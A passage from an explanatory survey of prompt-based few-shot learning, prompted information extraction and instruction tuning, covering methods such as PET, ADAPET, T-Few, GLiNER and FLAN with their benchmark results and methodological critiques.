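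Unrelated words worked nearly as well as sensible ones if the assignment of words to labels was lucky. Even the reversed words did no worse than a new output layer. So part of the benefit comes from reusing the model's trained connections to its vocabulary, whatever the words mean.

LM-BFF generates its patterns with T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. It gives T5 each training sentence with its label word and a gap on either side of that word, then searches for fillers that are likely across all the examples. For film reviews, T5 produced "A ___ one." and "All in all ___.", where the blank marks the label word's place. LM-BFF then fine-tunes a model with each candidate pattern and keeps the best. The generated patterns scored 92.3% on film reviews, slightly below the hand-written pattern's 92.7%, and 88.2% on sorting questions by type, above the hand-written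 pattern's 84.8%.

The second addition combines training with demonstrations. At each training step, the program adds one labelled example of each class to the input, drawn from the half of the examples most similar to that input. This raised accuracy on SNLI, the inference dataset, from 77.2% to 79.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.4%. With about 256 examples per class, ordinary fine-tuning caught up. Even with few examples, ordinary fine-tuning was better at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, perhaps because a model trained on normal text has seen few ungrammatical sentences. Gao and colleagues note that their method suits tasks with short inputs, few classes and a natural way to phrase the answer as a missing word.

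Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, changed the loss instead. PET compares the label words only with each other, so with probabilities of 5.5% for "great" and 1% for "terrible", the loss for a positive review is only 0.17. Their method, ADAPET, uses the probabilities over the whole vocabulary:

L_D = −log q(correct word) − Σ log(1 − q(wrong word))

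The first term alone is now 2.90, so training also takes probability away from words like "delicious" that stand for no class. The second term specifically lowers the probability of the wrong label words.

ADAPET also trains the model to predict words of the input from the label. It fills the gap with a label word, masks random words of the input, and trains the model to restore them if the label is correct and to avoid restoring them if it is wrong. Each labelled example therefore yields many training exercises. Without this training, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 75.0% on CB and from 75.1% to 64.3% on RTE.

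With ALBERT and the same 32 examples per task, ADAPET averaged 76.0 on the SuperGLUE test sets, slightly more than iPET. But Tam and colleagues used the full development sets, which contain many more labelled examples, to decide how many words to mask and which saved version of the model to keep.

### The price of a prompt in labelled examples

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the benefit of a cloze question as the number of labels it saved. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with either a new output layer or a pattern and label words, on anywhere from ten examples to the full training set. They used no unlabelled text and did not combine models. They repeated each run four times, for a total of 1,892 runs.

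For each method, they drew a curve of accuracy against the number of examples. The horizontal distance between the curves at a given accuracy is the number of extra examples the output layer needs to get there. With invented numbers, the curves might pass through these points:

| Accuracy | Examples needed with an output layer | Examples needed with a prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
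| 70% | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

If the curves are straight between these points, the average difference is 190 examples from 60% to 70% accuracy and 450 from 70% to 80%. Over the whole range it is 320, so the prompt is worth 320 examples. Le Scao and Rush did the same calculation by dividing the area between the two curves by the height of the range of accuracies that both curves reach.

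On MNLI, the result was about 3,500 examples, give or take 500. This is an average over all accuracy levels, and the curves are furthest apart where they flatten out, so it doesn't mean that someone with ten labelled pairs gains the equivalent of 3,500 more. Schick and Schütze's results allow a rough estimate at a single accuracy level. PET reached 74.7% with 100 MNLI examples and ordinary fine-tuning reached 73.1% with 1,000, so PET needed about 900 fewer labelled examples, though it also had unlabelled text.

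As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced the label words with random first names, so the model had to learn from training which name stood for which class.

| Task | Value of the prompt | Value with first names as label words |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (inference) | 282 | −122 |
| CB (inference) | 90 | 12 |
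| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | −424 | −70 |

On CB, which has only 250 training examples, nearly all the benefit came from the meaning of the words. On MNLI, which has 392,702, the names did almost as well because the model had enough data to learn what they stood for. The prompt hurt performance on WiC, where GPT-3 had also scored at chance.

These values are somewhat biased in favour of prompts, because Le Scao and Rush reported results for the best pattern on each task. They found that the choice of pattern usually mattered less than random variation between training runs.

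### Hidden labels behind few-shot results

A method that trains on 32 labelled examples and uses 500 others to choose its prompt has used 532 labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that much of the published success of few-shot methods depended on such extra labels. In what they called "true few-shot learning", prompts and training settings are also chosen using only the small training set.

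They tested how well a developer could choose under these conditions. The main task was to complete factual statements about 41 relations, such as where a person was born, with an average of 12 candidate prompts per relation and five labelled examples. They chose a prompt by cross-validation, testing each candidate on each of the five examples in turn with the other four in the input. They also tried a related criterion that scores a prompt on each example with only the earlier examples in the input.

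The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For models with up to 6.7 billion weights, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Using 40 examples instead of five did not clearly help.

Perez and colleagues applied the same restriction to ADAPET, with 16 combinations of masking rate and training length. Averaged over four training sets, the settings chosen using the 32 examples scored 73.0 or 73.4 on SuperGLUE's development sets, depending on the selection criterion. Choosing settings at random would have averaged 73.9, and the best settings 77.2. ADAPET's published lead over PET and iPET disappeared, although the comparison is inexact because the published scores come from a single training set.

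They were also sceptical of claims that a method had used no extra labels. PET's settings came from earlier work and practical considerations, but it is hard to design such an elaborate procedure without ever checking whether it works.

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that a developer doesn't have to choose a prompt if the method can use several. They wrote 23 patterns for each of three datasets (Yelp, AG's News and Yahoo) and trained on 10 or 100 examples. PET with all 23 patterns was more accurate than the best single pattern every time, and four patterns were enough to come close to that accuracy. Adding patterns made of random words, with random label words, hardly changed the accuracy, even when they outnumbered the good ones. The same learning rates also worked best on all three datasets, so a developer could reuse them on a new task.

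To avoid the need for real unlabelled text, another experiment had GPT-2 write new reviews, news stories and questions from one or two examples, which PET then labelled. Accuracy stayed within one point of that with real texts in every case except iPET on Yahoo with ten examples.

The stronger part of the reply is a test on RAFT, a benchmark of eleven practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each. RAFT has no development sets and its test labels are secret, so nobody can tune a prompt on them. PET averaged a macro-F1 of 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without special expertise. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, at least 27 of which had no examples among the 50. Schick and Schütze had the models answer yes or no for each category, then trained a single classifier on the results. It scored 59.3, compared with 60.7 for people and 29.9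 for GPT-3. PET did much worse than people at detecting hate speech in tweets, scoring 48.3 to their 72.2.

This answers the objection about choosing prompts, at least for classifying short texts, but it doesn't solve the problem of evaluation. PET's RAFT scores ranged from 48.3 to 90.8, and a developer with 50 labels and no test set has little way of predicting where in that range a new task will fall.

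### From label words to small sets of trained weights

PET changes all of a model's weights, so every task needs its own copy of the model. This is practical for ALBERT, but each copy of a model with billions of weights takes a lot of storage. Later methods train only a small number of weights and keep the rest fixed.

A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed in front of the input, where the vectors of ordinary words would be. AutoPrompt had searched for real words to put there, but training can adjust the vectors of a soft prompt freely because they don't have to match any word. *FewCLUE* (2021), which introduced a Chinese few-shot benchmark, describes an early version called P-tuning that stores the vectors in unused entries of the model's vocabulary. Soft prompts take up very little space, but people can't read them, and they may be hard to train on few examples. Liu, Tam and colleagues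 (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, couldn't get reasonable accuracy from soft prompts, though earlier researchers had matched full fine-tuning with them.

The T-Few method multiplies some of the model's internal values by trained numbers. For example, multiplying the values 2, −1 and 4 by the trained numbers 1.5, 1 and 0 gives 3, −1 and 0. The trained numbers all start at 1, so the model is unchanged before training. T-Few applies this to T0, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights that had already been trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Like ADAPET, T-Few also lowers the probability of wrong answers during training. The trained numbers for a task take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for the model.

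T-Few reached a median accuracy of 72.4% on nine datasets from tasks that T0 had not been trained on, using 20 to 70 labelled examples for each dataset. GPT-3 with demonstrations reached 66.6%. RAFT is the better test, because T-Few's developers had used the nine datasets to design the method. T-Few scored 75.8 on RAFT, above the human score of 73.5.

GPT-3 used over 1,000 times as much computation as T-Few to classify one text, partly because it had to process about 41 demonstrations each time. Storing the processed demonstrations would cut this by a factor of about 41, but GPT-3 would still need roughly 30 times as much computation as T-Few. Training T-Few for a task took half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2.

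SetFit uses no prompt. It trains a sentence encoder on pairs of labelled examples to give texts of the same class similar vectors and texts of different classes dissimilar ones. Sixteen examples make 120 pairs. A simple classifier then learns to predict the class from the vector. An early entry under the name SetFit scored 66.9 on RAFT, but Schick and Schütze could not find a description of it at the time, so we can learn little about the two methods by comparing its score with PET's.

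Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, have become a standard way to fine-tune open models such as Llama and Qwen. They leave a weight matrix W unchanged and add the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. After training, a program can add the product of B and A to W, so the model runs as fast as before. In Liu, Tam and colleagues' comparison, T-Few's multipliers beat full fine-tuning, but no other method did, including low-rank adapters. That result comes from one 3-billion-weight model and very small training sets.

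Developers still train models on labelled examples and read the answer from the model's own word probabilities, as in the decision model JevLite. They have much less reason to use the full PET procedure, with its several patterns and a dozen models, now that a model trained on instructions can label the unlabelled texts from a single prompt. They can then train a small classifier on those labels, as in PET's third step.

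Masked models can also be trained with instructions. Clavié and colleagues (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, trained BERT-like models on tasks phrased as instructions. The models classify by filling in the answer, so they don't need a new output layer for each task.

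## Prompting for extraction: facts, relations, names and fields

With label scoring, the worst result a program can get is the wrong label from a closed list. Extraction means pulling particular pieces of information out of a text, such as names or the amount due on an invoice, so the possible answers change with every text. An answer is usually a span, a run of neighbouring words. Take this sentence:

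> Ana Ruiz opened Casa Lume in Porto in 2019, and in May Ruiz sold Casa Lume to a hotel group.

A request for every mention of a person, restaurant, city or dish should return five spans: "Ana Ruiz", "Ruiz", "Casa Lume" twice, and "Porto", with no dish. A model can return the wrong number of spans, give a span the wrong type, or start or end it in the wrong place. Most tests count a span as correct only if its type and both boundaries match the labelled answer, so "in Porto" is marked wrong, just as "Lisbon" would be.

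### Relations as reading questions

A relation links two things, as "founder" links Casa Lume to Ana Ruiz. Older relation extractors learned a fixed set of relations from labelled sentences and could not handle new ones. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) turned each relation into questions written by crowd workers, such as "Where did x study?" for the place of someone's education. A reading model then picked the answer from a sentence. Automatically matching known facts with sentences produced a very large training set.

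The reading models of the time always returned a span, even though a sentence often doesn't contain the answer. Levy and colleagues added a trained "no answer" score that is compared with the scores of the spans. They also trained the model on questions paired with sentences that don't answer them. An example would be asking where Ana Ruiz studied and supplying the sentence above.

On relations absent from training, the method reached an F1 of 41.1. Models that received an identifier for the relation instead of a question scored between 0 and 4.3, since an identifier the model has never seen carries no information. Most of the score therefore came from phrasing the relation as a question, but an F1 of 41 is too low for the results to go into a database unchecked.

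### Facts without a text to read

A cloze question can also ask for a fact without supplying a text that contains it, so the model has to rely on what it retained from training. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test called LAMA from questions like "Dante was born in ___". They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The largest part of LAMA covers 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written pattern per relation. All answers are single tokens.

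The larger BERT got 32.3% of these facts right. A trained relation extractor scored 33.8%, although it received sentences stating the facts and generous help with matching names. BERT scored highest, at 74.5%, on relations that pair each subject with one answer, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several answers. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. For example, it ranked Rome just above the correct answer, Florence, as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti.

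Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, which makes BERT's result less impressive. Jiang and colleagues, whose alternative wordings improved the smaller BERT's score, noticed that French was the answer to more than half of the questions about native languages, so they also computed a score in which every distinct answer counts equally. On that score, always giving the most common answer gets 2.2%, and the gain from better wordings shrinks from 8.5 points to 3.8. Some individual gains were still large. "x who converted to y" was 60 points more accurate for religion than "x is affiliated with the y religion", and changing "plays in" to "plays at" added 23 points for athletes' positions.

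Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, argued that much of the LAMA score reflects the prompt rather than knowledge. They built a second dataset with the same 41 relations, in which each answer to a relation occurs equally often. The larger BERT's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new dataset. The five answers it gave most often for each relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the new dataset, where the five most common correct answers cover only 8%. When Cao and colleagues masked the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___", the distribution of predictions stayed similar for more than half of the relations.

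They also found that patterns scored better when they happened to make the model more likely to give answers common in LAMA. On questions about where someone worked, "x used to work in y" gave the right answer 11% of the time and "x was born in y" 40%. The second pattern is about birthplace, so its higher score can't mean that it retrieves workplaces better.

The drop to 16.5% may overstate the problem, because a dataset with evenly spread answers contains more rare ones, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does better on answers it saw often in training. The score is also far above the 1.7% from constant guessing on the new dataset, so the subject of the question does matter. But the experiment with masked subjects doesn't depend on rare answers, and other tests support its result. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added negations to LAMA's questions,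 or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___." BERT's accuracy drops sharply after such changes, according to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research.

Models have since become much better at answering from memory, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies recall, rather than missing knowledge, as the remaining bottleneck. More usefully for extraction, Cao and colleagues found that adding a passage to the question helped BERT mainly when the passage contained the answer or let the model reconstruct it, so someone who needs the facts in a document should put the document in the prompt.

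### Testing every span against every type

A program can use cloze questions to find names in a text by testing every span. In *Template-Based Named Entity Recognition Using BART*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2021) filled statements such as "Porto is a location entity" with each candidate span and each type. BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, computed how likely each statement was given the sentence. The program also scored "Porto is not a named entity" and chose the label whose statement scored highest. If two overlapping spans received different labels, the program kept the one with the higher score.

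The number of statements grows quickly. The sentence about Ana Ruiz has 20 words. If spans can have up to five words, there are 20 spans of one word, 19 of two, 18 of three, 17 of four and 16 of five, which makes 90. Testing each span against four types takes 360 statements, and the "not a named entity" statements add 90, for a total of 450 to find five mentions. Cui and colleagues allowed spans of up to eight words, which would give 132 spans for this sentence.

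The method did well with few labels. After training on ten examples per type, it reached an F1 of 46.0 on restaurant queries, while a BERT model that tags each word reached 21.8. With 500 examples per type, the scores were 65.0 and 61.3. The prompt's wording affected the score even though the model was trained on it. On news text, "is a … entity" scored 95.3 and "should be tagged as …" scored 76.8.

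### Type definitions and a structured reply

A model that follows instructions can write out the list of names, so the program doesn't have to try every span. The prompt defines the types and sets the format of the reply. But the model can then write something that isn't in the text.

In 2023, several teams used instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, to make models better at extraction. For *InstructUIE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected 32 datasets of names, relations and events. Each input contains an instruction, the permitted types and the text. The model has 11 billion weights and outputs pairs such as "city: Porto", or "None". On relation types absent from its training data, it reached F1 scores of 39.6 and 35.2 on two datasets, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for ChatGPT.

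Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used no human labels in *UniversalNER*. ChatGPT listed the names in about 46,000 passages and assigned each a type without a preset list, producing 13,020 types in all. They then trained Meta's LLaMA to answer a separate question for each type by listing the matching names. Asking about all types at once lowered F1 by 3.3 points.

At first the training data contained only questions about types present in the passage. When Zhou and colleagues added questions about absent types, with an empty list as the answer, the average F1 on seven new datasets rose from 31.5 to 53.4. This is the clearest evidence that a model has to learn when to return nothing. Absent answers can also distort the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues found that InstructUIE's scoring script counted "None" as a correctly found name in passages without any. With this error corrected, InstructUIE's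 average on 20 datasets it had trained on fell from 85.2 to 81.2, only about a point above BERT's.

A type's name may not be enough to tell the model what to extract, because datasets define types differently. They disagree, for example, on whether "she" counts as a person. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, put the annotation guidelines into the prompt as Python code. Each type is a class, with its definition as a comment and a few examples, and the model replies with a list of instances such as Metric(span="accuracy"). To stop the model from relying on familiar names, they sometimes replaced a type's name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1" during training. They also reworded definitions and removed types at random. On datasets the model had trained on, the guidelines made little difference, and the average score was 73.0 with them and 73.3 without. They help with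 new types, where the model has no labelled examples to learn the rules from.

Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, returned to testing every span against every type, but in a single run. An encoder reads the type names and the text together and produces a vector for each type and for each span of up to 12 words. The program multiplies the two vectors and turns the result into a probability:

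p(span has type t) = σ(S · q_t)

where S is the span's vector, q_t is the type's vector, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program keeps spans above 0.5 and drops the lower-scoring one when two overlap. For the sentence about Ana Ruiz, the 360 queries become 360 cheap multiplications. GLiNER can't invent a name because it only selects spans from the text.

The table shows F1 scores on datasets that the specialised models had not trained on, as Zaratiana and colleagues compiled them.

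| Model | Weights | Film queries | Restaurant queries | Politics | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | not public | 5.3 | 32.8 | 68.5 | 47.5 |
| InstructUIE | 11 billion | 63.0 | 21.0 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| UniversalNER | 13 billion | 48.7 | 36.2 | 61.4 | 55.6 |
| GoLLIE | 7 billion | 63.0 | 43.4 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GLiNER, small | 50 million | 46.9 | 33.3 | 61.5 | 52.7 |
| GLiNER, large | 300 million | 57.2 | 42.9 | 72.6 | 60.9 |

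The large GLiNER model had the best average score, with a small fraction of its competitors' parameters. But the entity types were less new to these models than the datasets were, because the passages that UniversalNER and GLiNER trained on are full of people, organisations and locations. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of how well the models recognise types they have never seen.

The ChatGPT row is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues measured 41.0 for ChatGPT on film queries, where the table gives 5.3, and their scores for the seven datasets average 52.9. On politics, published results for the same OpenAI model range from about 20, in a study that Sainz and colleagues cite, to 68.5. Differences in prompts and scoring can therefore reverse many of the rankings between ChatGPT and the specialised models.

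Labeled training data still made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. On another 20 datasets, the large GLiNER averaged 47.8 without training on them and 82.9 after fine-tuning.

### Current models against trained extractors

Models trained for extraction still outperform prompted ones in the 2026 studies of names and relations, though these studies mostly tested open models. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared nine open language models with BERT models trained on the task. Without such training, all nine did worse than the BERT models. The best of the nine, Google's medical model MedGemma with 27 billion weights, had an F1 of 0.337 under lenient scoring and 0.218 when the span had to match exactly.

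Boundaries are also the main difficulty in *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026). With only an instruction, the model it tested found the right relation in 56% of the English cases, but got the relation and both names exactly right in only 32%. One demonstration raised the second figure to 37%, and more did not raise it further. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters raised it to 72% in English, and from 29% to 67% in Romanian. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with under a billion weights rival the leading language models on relation extraction when the larger models are given no examples.

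The leading general models extract information from whole documents more accurately than specialised services do. The fields to fill in, such as the supplier and total of an invoice, are listed in a schema. *ExtractBench Pro* (November 2026) tested ten coding agents, which can write and run programs, and eight configurations of commercial extraction services. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were the most accurate but cost more per page. One service, LlamaExtract, came close to the best agent at a lower cost. No system extracted more than 61% of the documents without an error. The documents were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so systems should make fewer errors on ordinary invoices. The agents' mistakes included ignoring definitions given in the document itself, which resembles language models' trouble with unusual label definitions.

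Long schemas have been a separate problem. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark Contextual AI published in February, none of the leading models produced valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields. In one domain, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5% passed the content check. Constrained output could have fixed the format but not the values. An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), tested 14 methods on 370 documents in July. Results varied widely with the kind of difficulty, so a single average is a poor guide to performance on a particular set of documents.

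Small models can fail at extraction by returning the schema instead of the values. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 government forms, and this error lowered the scores of some models with fewer than 4 billion weights by 45 to 65 points. Fine-tuning a model with 2 billion weights for extraction added 81 points. Supplying the text with its original layout added 3 to 18 points, more than the image of the page did.

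### From a text to checked output

For the sentence about Ana Ruiz, a prompt could look like this:

> Find every mention of the following types in the text.
>
> person: the name of a human being, without titles. Pronouns don't count.
> restaurant: the name of a place that serves food.
> city: the name of a city, without prepositions.
> dish: a dish or drink that the restaurant serves.
>
> Copy each mention exactly as it appears in the text. If a name appears more than once, list it each time. If there is no mention of a type, return an empty list.
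>
> Reply only with JSON in this form: {"person": [], "restaurant": [], "city": [], "dish": []}

Suppose the model returns "Ana Ruiz" as a person, "Casa Lume" as a restaurant, "in Porto" as a city and "seafood rice" as a dish. Two of the four spans are correct and the sentence has five mentions, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.40, and F1 is 0.44.

A program first checks that the reply is valid JSON and uses only the four permitted types, then looks for each string in the text. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) discards any name that doesn't occur word for word. This check removes "seafood rice". "Casa Lume" occurs twice, so the program adds the second mention. "In Porto" also occurs in the text, so correcting it requires another rule that strips prepositions from city names. The program now has four correct spans but lacks the second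 "Ruiz", because the model didn't return the name in that form. Precision is 1.00, recall is 0.80, and F1 is 0.89.

Searching for repeats can also introduce errors. If a text mentions a person called May, the program would mark the month too. The prompt in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* avoids this by having the model copy the passage and mark each chosen name and its type in place. This makes each name's position clear, but the program has to check that the model left the rest of the passage unchanged.

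| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented span | The string doesn't occur in the text | Discard it, after allowing for differences in spacing and hyphens |
| Wrong boundaries | Exact-match scores are far below scores that accept overlaps | Add rules for titles, articles and units to the prompt |
| Missed repeats | A string occurs more often in the text than in the reply | Search for it, and have a person check ambiguous names |
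| Answer where none exists | The model rarely returns an empty list | Test it on texts known to contain no answer |

A model sometimes finds the right item but marks its boundaries differently from the labelled answer. For "any asian cuisine around", UniversalNER returned "asian cuisine" as the type of cuisine, while the labelled answer was "asian". Giving half credit for such overlaps raised its average score from 53.4 to 56.7, so full credit would add about 6.6 points in total. Most of its errors were therefore missed names, wrong types or spans it should not have extracted. A string search can't detect a wrong type, or a real amount from the invoice in the wrong field, so a developer also needs a sample of documents that people have labelled in full.

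## Training a model on many instructions so that it can do new tasks

Several teams developed instruction tuning in 2021 for language tasks in general, so that a model could also follow instructions for tasks outside its training data. InstructUIE and GoLLIE later applied the method to information extraction.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wanted to fix a weakness of GPT-3, which often performed much worse without demonstrations in the prompt. They suspected that such prompts are too unlike the text a model has trained on. Before instruction tuning, when they gave their own model the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". With such instructions, it scored close to zero on most tasks that require a written answer.

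### FLAN's training data

Wei and colleagues started with a left-to-right model of 137 billion weights, which Google had trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, conversations and Wikipedia. They turned it into FLAN in five steps:

1. They collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference.
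2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. Up to three of the ten turned the task around. For film reviews, such a template asks for a review with a given sentiment.
3. For classification tasks, they added the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the permitted answers, as a remedy for competing wordings.
4. They took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and put each example into a randomly chosen template.
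5. They trained the model on the mixture for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each.

One of the templates for natural language inference looks like this when filled in with a simple pair of sentences:

> Mia likes pie.
>
> Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Mia hates pie"?
>
> OPTIONS:
> - Yes
> - It's impossible to say
> - No

The correct continuation is "No". Another template labels the two sentences "Premise" and "Hypothesis" and asks whether the first entails the second.

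Even with a limit of 30,000 examples per dataset, large datasets would crowd out small ones. FLAN's training program therefore sampled from each dataset in proportion to its size, but treated any dataset with more than 3,000 examples as if it had 3,000. The table shows the effect on an invented mixture of three datasets.

| Examples in the dataset | Share without a limit | Share if at most 3,000 count |
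|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 97.4% | 47.6% |
| 5,000 | 2.4% | 47.6% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Instruction tuning used about 246 million tokens in total, a ten-thousandth of what the model had processed before. That is too little text to teach a model much French or many facts, so the tuning probably changed mainly how the model responds to instructions.

### Holding out a whole cluster

If FLAN had trained on six inference datasets, a test on a seventh would only show that it can handle new sentences. Wei and colleagues therefore counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from its cluster. Where two clusters were too similar, they removed both:

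| Cluster in the test | Clusters left out of training |
|---|---|
| Translation | Translation |
| Natural language inference | Natural language inference, paraphrase detection |
| Reading comprehension | Reading comprehension, reading comprehension with common sense |
| Commonsense reasoning | Commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension with common sense |

Paraphrase detection had to be left out of training because two sentences with the same meaning follow from each other, so training a model to spot paraphrases also trains it to do inference.

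Testing translation as a new task requires a model that hasn't trained on translation. Each tested cluster of tasks therefore needed its own model, trained on the other clusters. The published FLAN scores come from several such models, each of which took around 60 hours to train on 128 processor cores.

### FLAN against GPT-3

For each dataset, Wei and colleagues reported the average score over up to ten templates and the score of the template that did best on development data. With the best template, FLAN without demonstrations beat GPT-3 without demonstrations on 20 of 25 datasets, and beat GPT-3 with demonstrations on 10 of them. The table gives FLAN's average over templates for six datasets, as the percentage of correct answers except for translation.

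| Dataset | FLAN's base model | GPT-3 | GPT-3 with demonstrations | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (ANLI, second round) | 39.9 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| Choosing the end of a story (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Easy school science questions (ARC) | 76.4 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 79.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 51.0 | 71.6 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
| French to English, BLEU | 7.2 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.5 |
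| Natural Questions | 3.2 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 18.6 |

When GPT-3 was given demonstrations, FLAN came close to it on translation but not on Natural Questions, where the model has to know the fact. The comparison with FLAN's base model is the most informative because the two differ only in instruction tuning. It slightly favors FLAN, since the base model had to use prompts that Brown and colleagues had written for GPT-3.

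The counts of 20 and 10 datasets aren't strictly zero-shot results, because choosing a template takes labelled examples, usually 200 per dataset. Perez and colleagues objected to this kind of hidden use of labels. Brown and colleagues had also tuned prompts on development data, so the comparison with GPT-3 is reasonably fair, but for someone without labels the averages across templates are a better guide. The average and best-template scores differ most on the small inference dataset CB, where FLAN averaged 64.1% and reached 83.9% with the best template. CB has only 56 test examples, so each one changes the score by almost two percentage points.

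The web text used to train FLAN's base model could also have contained test questions. Wei and colleagues removed test items that shared word sequences with the training text and scored the rest separately. The score did not drop on most datasets, but it fell by more than 1% on two that involve continuing a text. Some datasets had too few items left for a reliable comparison.

FLAN did not improve on tasks that only require finishing a sentence, and instruction tuning made its smaller versions worse at new tasks.

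### Four more collections of tasks

Other teams tried the same idea with much smaller models and quite different instructions. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) used the instructions researchers had written for the crowd workers who built nine existing datasets. These instructions contain definitions, warnings, and good and bad examples. The team split them into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or inventing a wrong answer, and called the collection Natural Instructions. People who followed the instructions were right more than 96% of the time. The team trained BART, which has 140 million weights, about a thousandth as many as FLAN.

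For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) collected prompts through an open call. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions contributed, producing 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The team trained T5 on some of these prompts to produce T0, the model on which T-Few is based. Without demonstrations, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at a sixteenth of the size. Sanh and colleagues did not use labelled data to choose a prompt, and instead reported the median over all prompts for a dataset. The score from a single prompt can be unrepresentative. When they ran GPT-3 on the inference dataset RTE, the prompt from Brown and colleagues' paper reached 58.8%, while nine others had a median of 53%, close to guessing.

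Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, trained GPT-2 with 770 million weights on inputs without instructions. Each input contained 16 demonstrations of one task and a new case, and the aim was to make the model better at picking up a task from demonstrations. The tasks came from a pool of 142 datasets.

The largest collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, has 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Each task has a definition, and these average 57 words, whereas FLAN's instructions average 8. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled the collection with the help of 88 contributors. They trained T5 on 757 of the tasks to produce Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 new tasks in English. All models in the comparison received each task's definition and two examples, and were scored with ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE.

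| Model | Weights | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of one of the examples | – | 28.5 |
| T5 before instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on labelled examples of the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

T0 is hardly better here than T5 without instruction tuning, although it matched GPT-3 on other datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long task definitions differ too much from the prompts T0 was trained on. If so, instruction tuning partly teaches a model to handle one style of instruction, and some of Tk-Instruct's lead comes from training on the same format as the test.

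### More tasks, more examples, more wordings

Training a model on more kinds of task usually improves its results on new ones. Wei and colleagues kept three task clusters for testing and added seven others to the training data one at a time, starting with the largest. Average performance on the test clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis. They tried only one order, and sentiment analysis might have helped more if it had come first, so the experiment can't show which cluster helps most. In a separate comparison, using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results by almost 10%.

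Wang and colleagues found that scores were still rising at 757 training tasks, but each further gain required multiplying the number of tasks. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 48.4 scored by a version with 3 billion weights trained on 128 tasks, so more tasks can make up for a smaller model. Adding more examples of the same task helped much less, and scores stopped rising at 64 examples per task.

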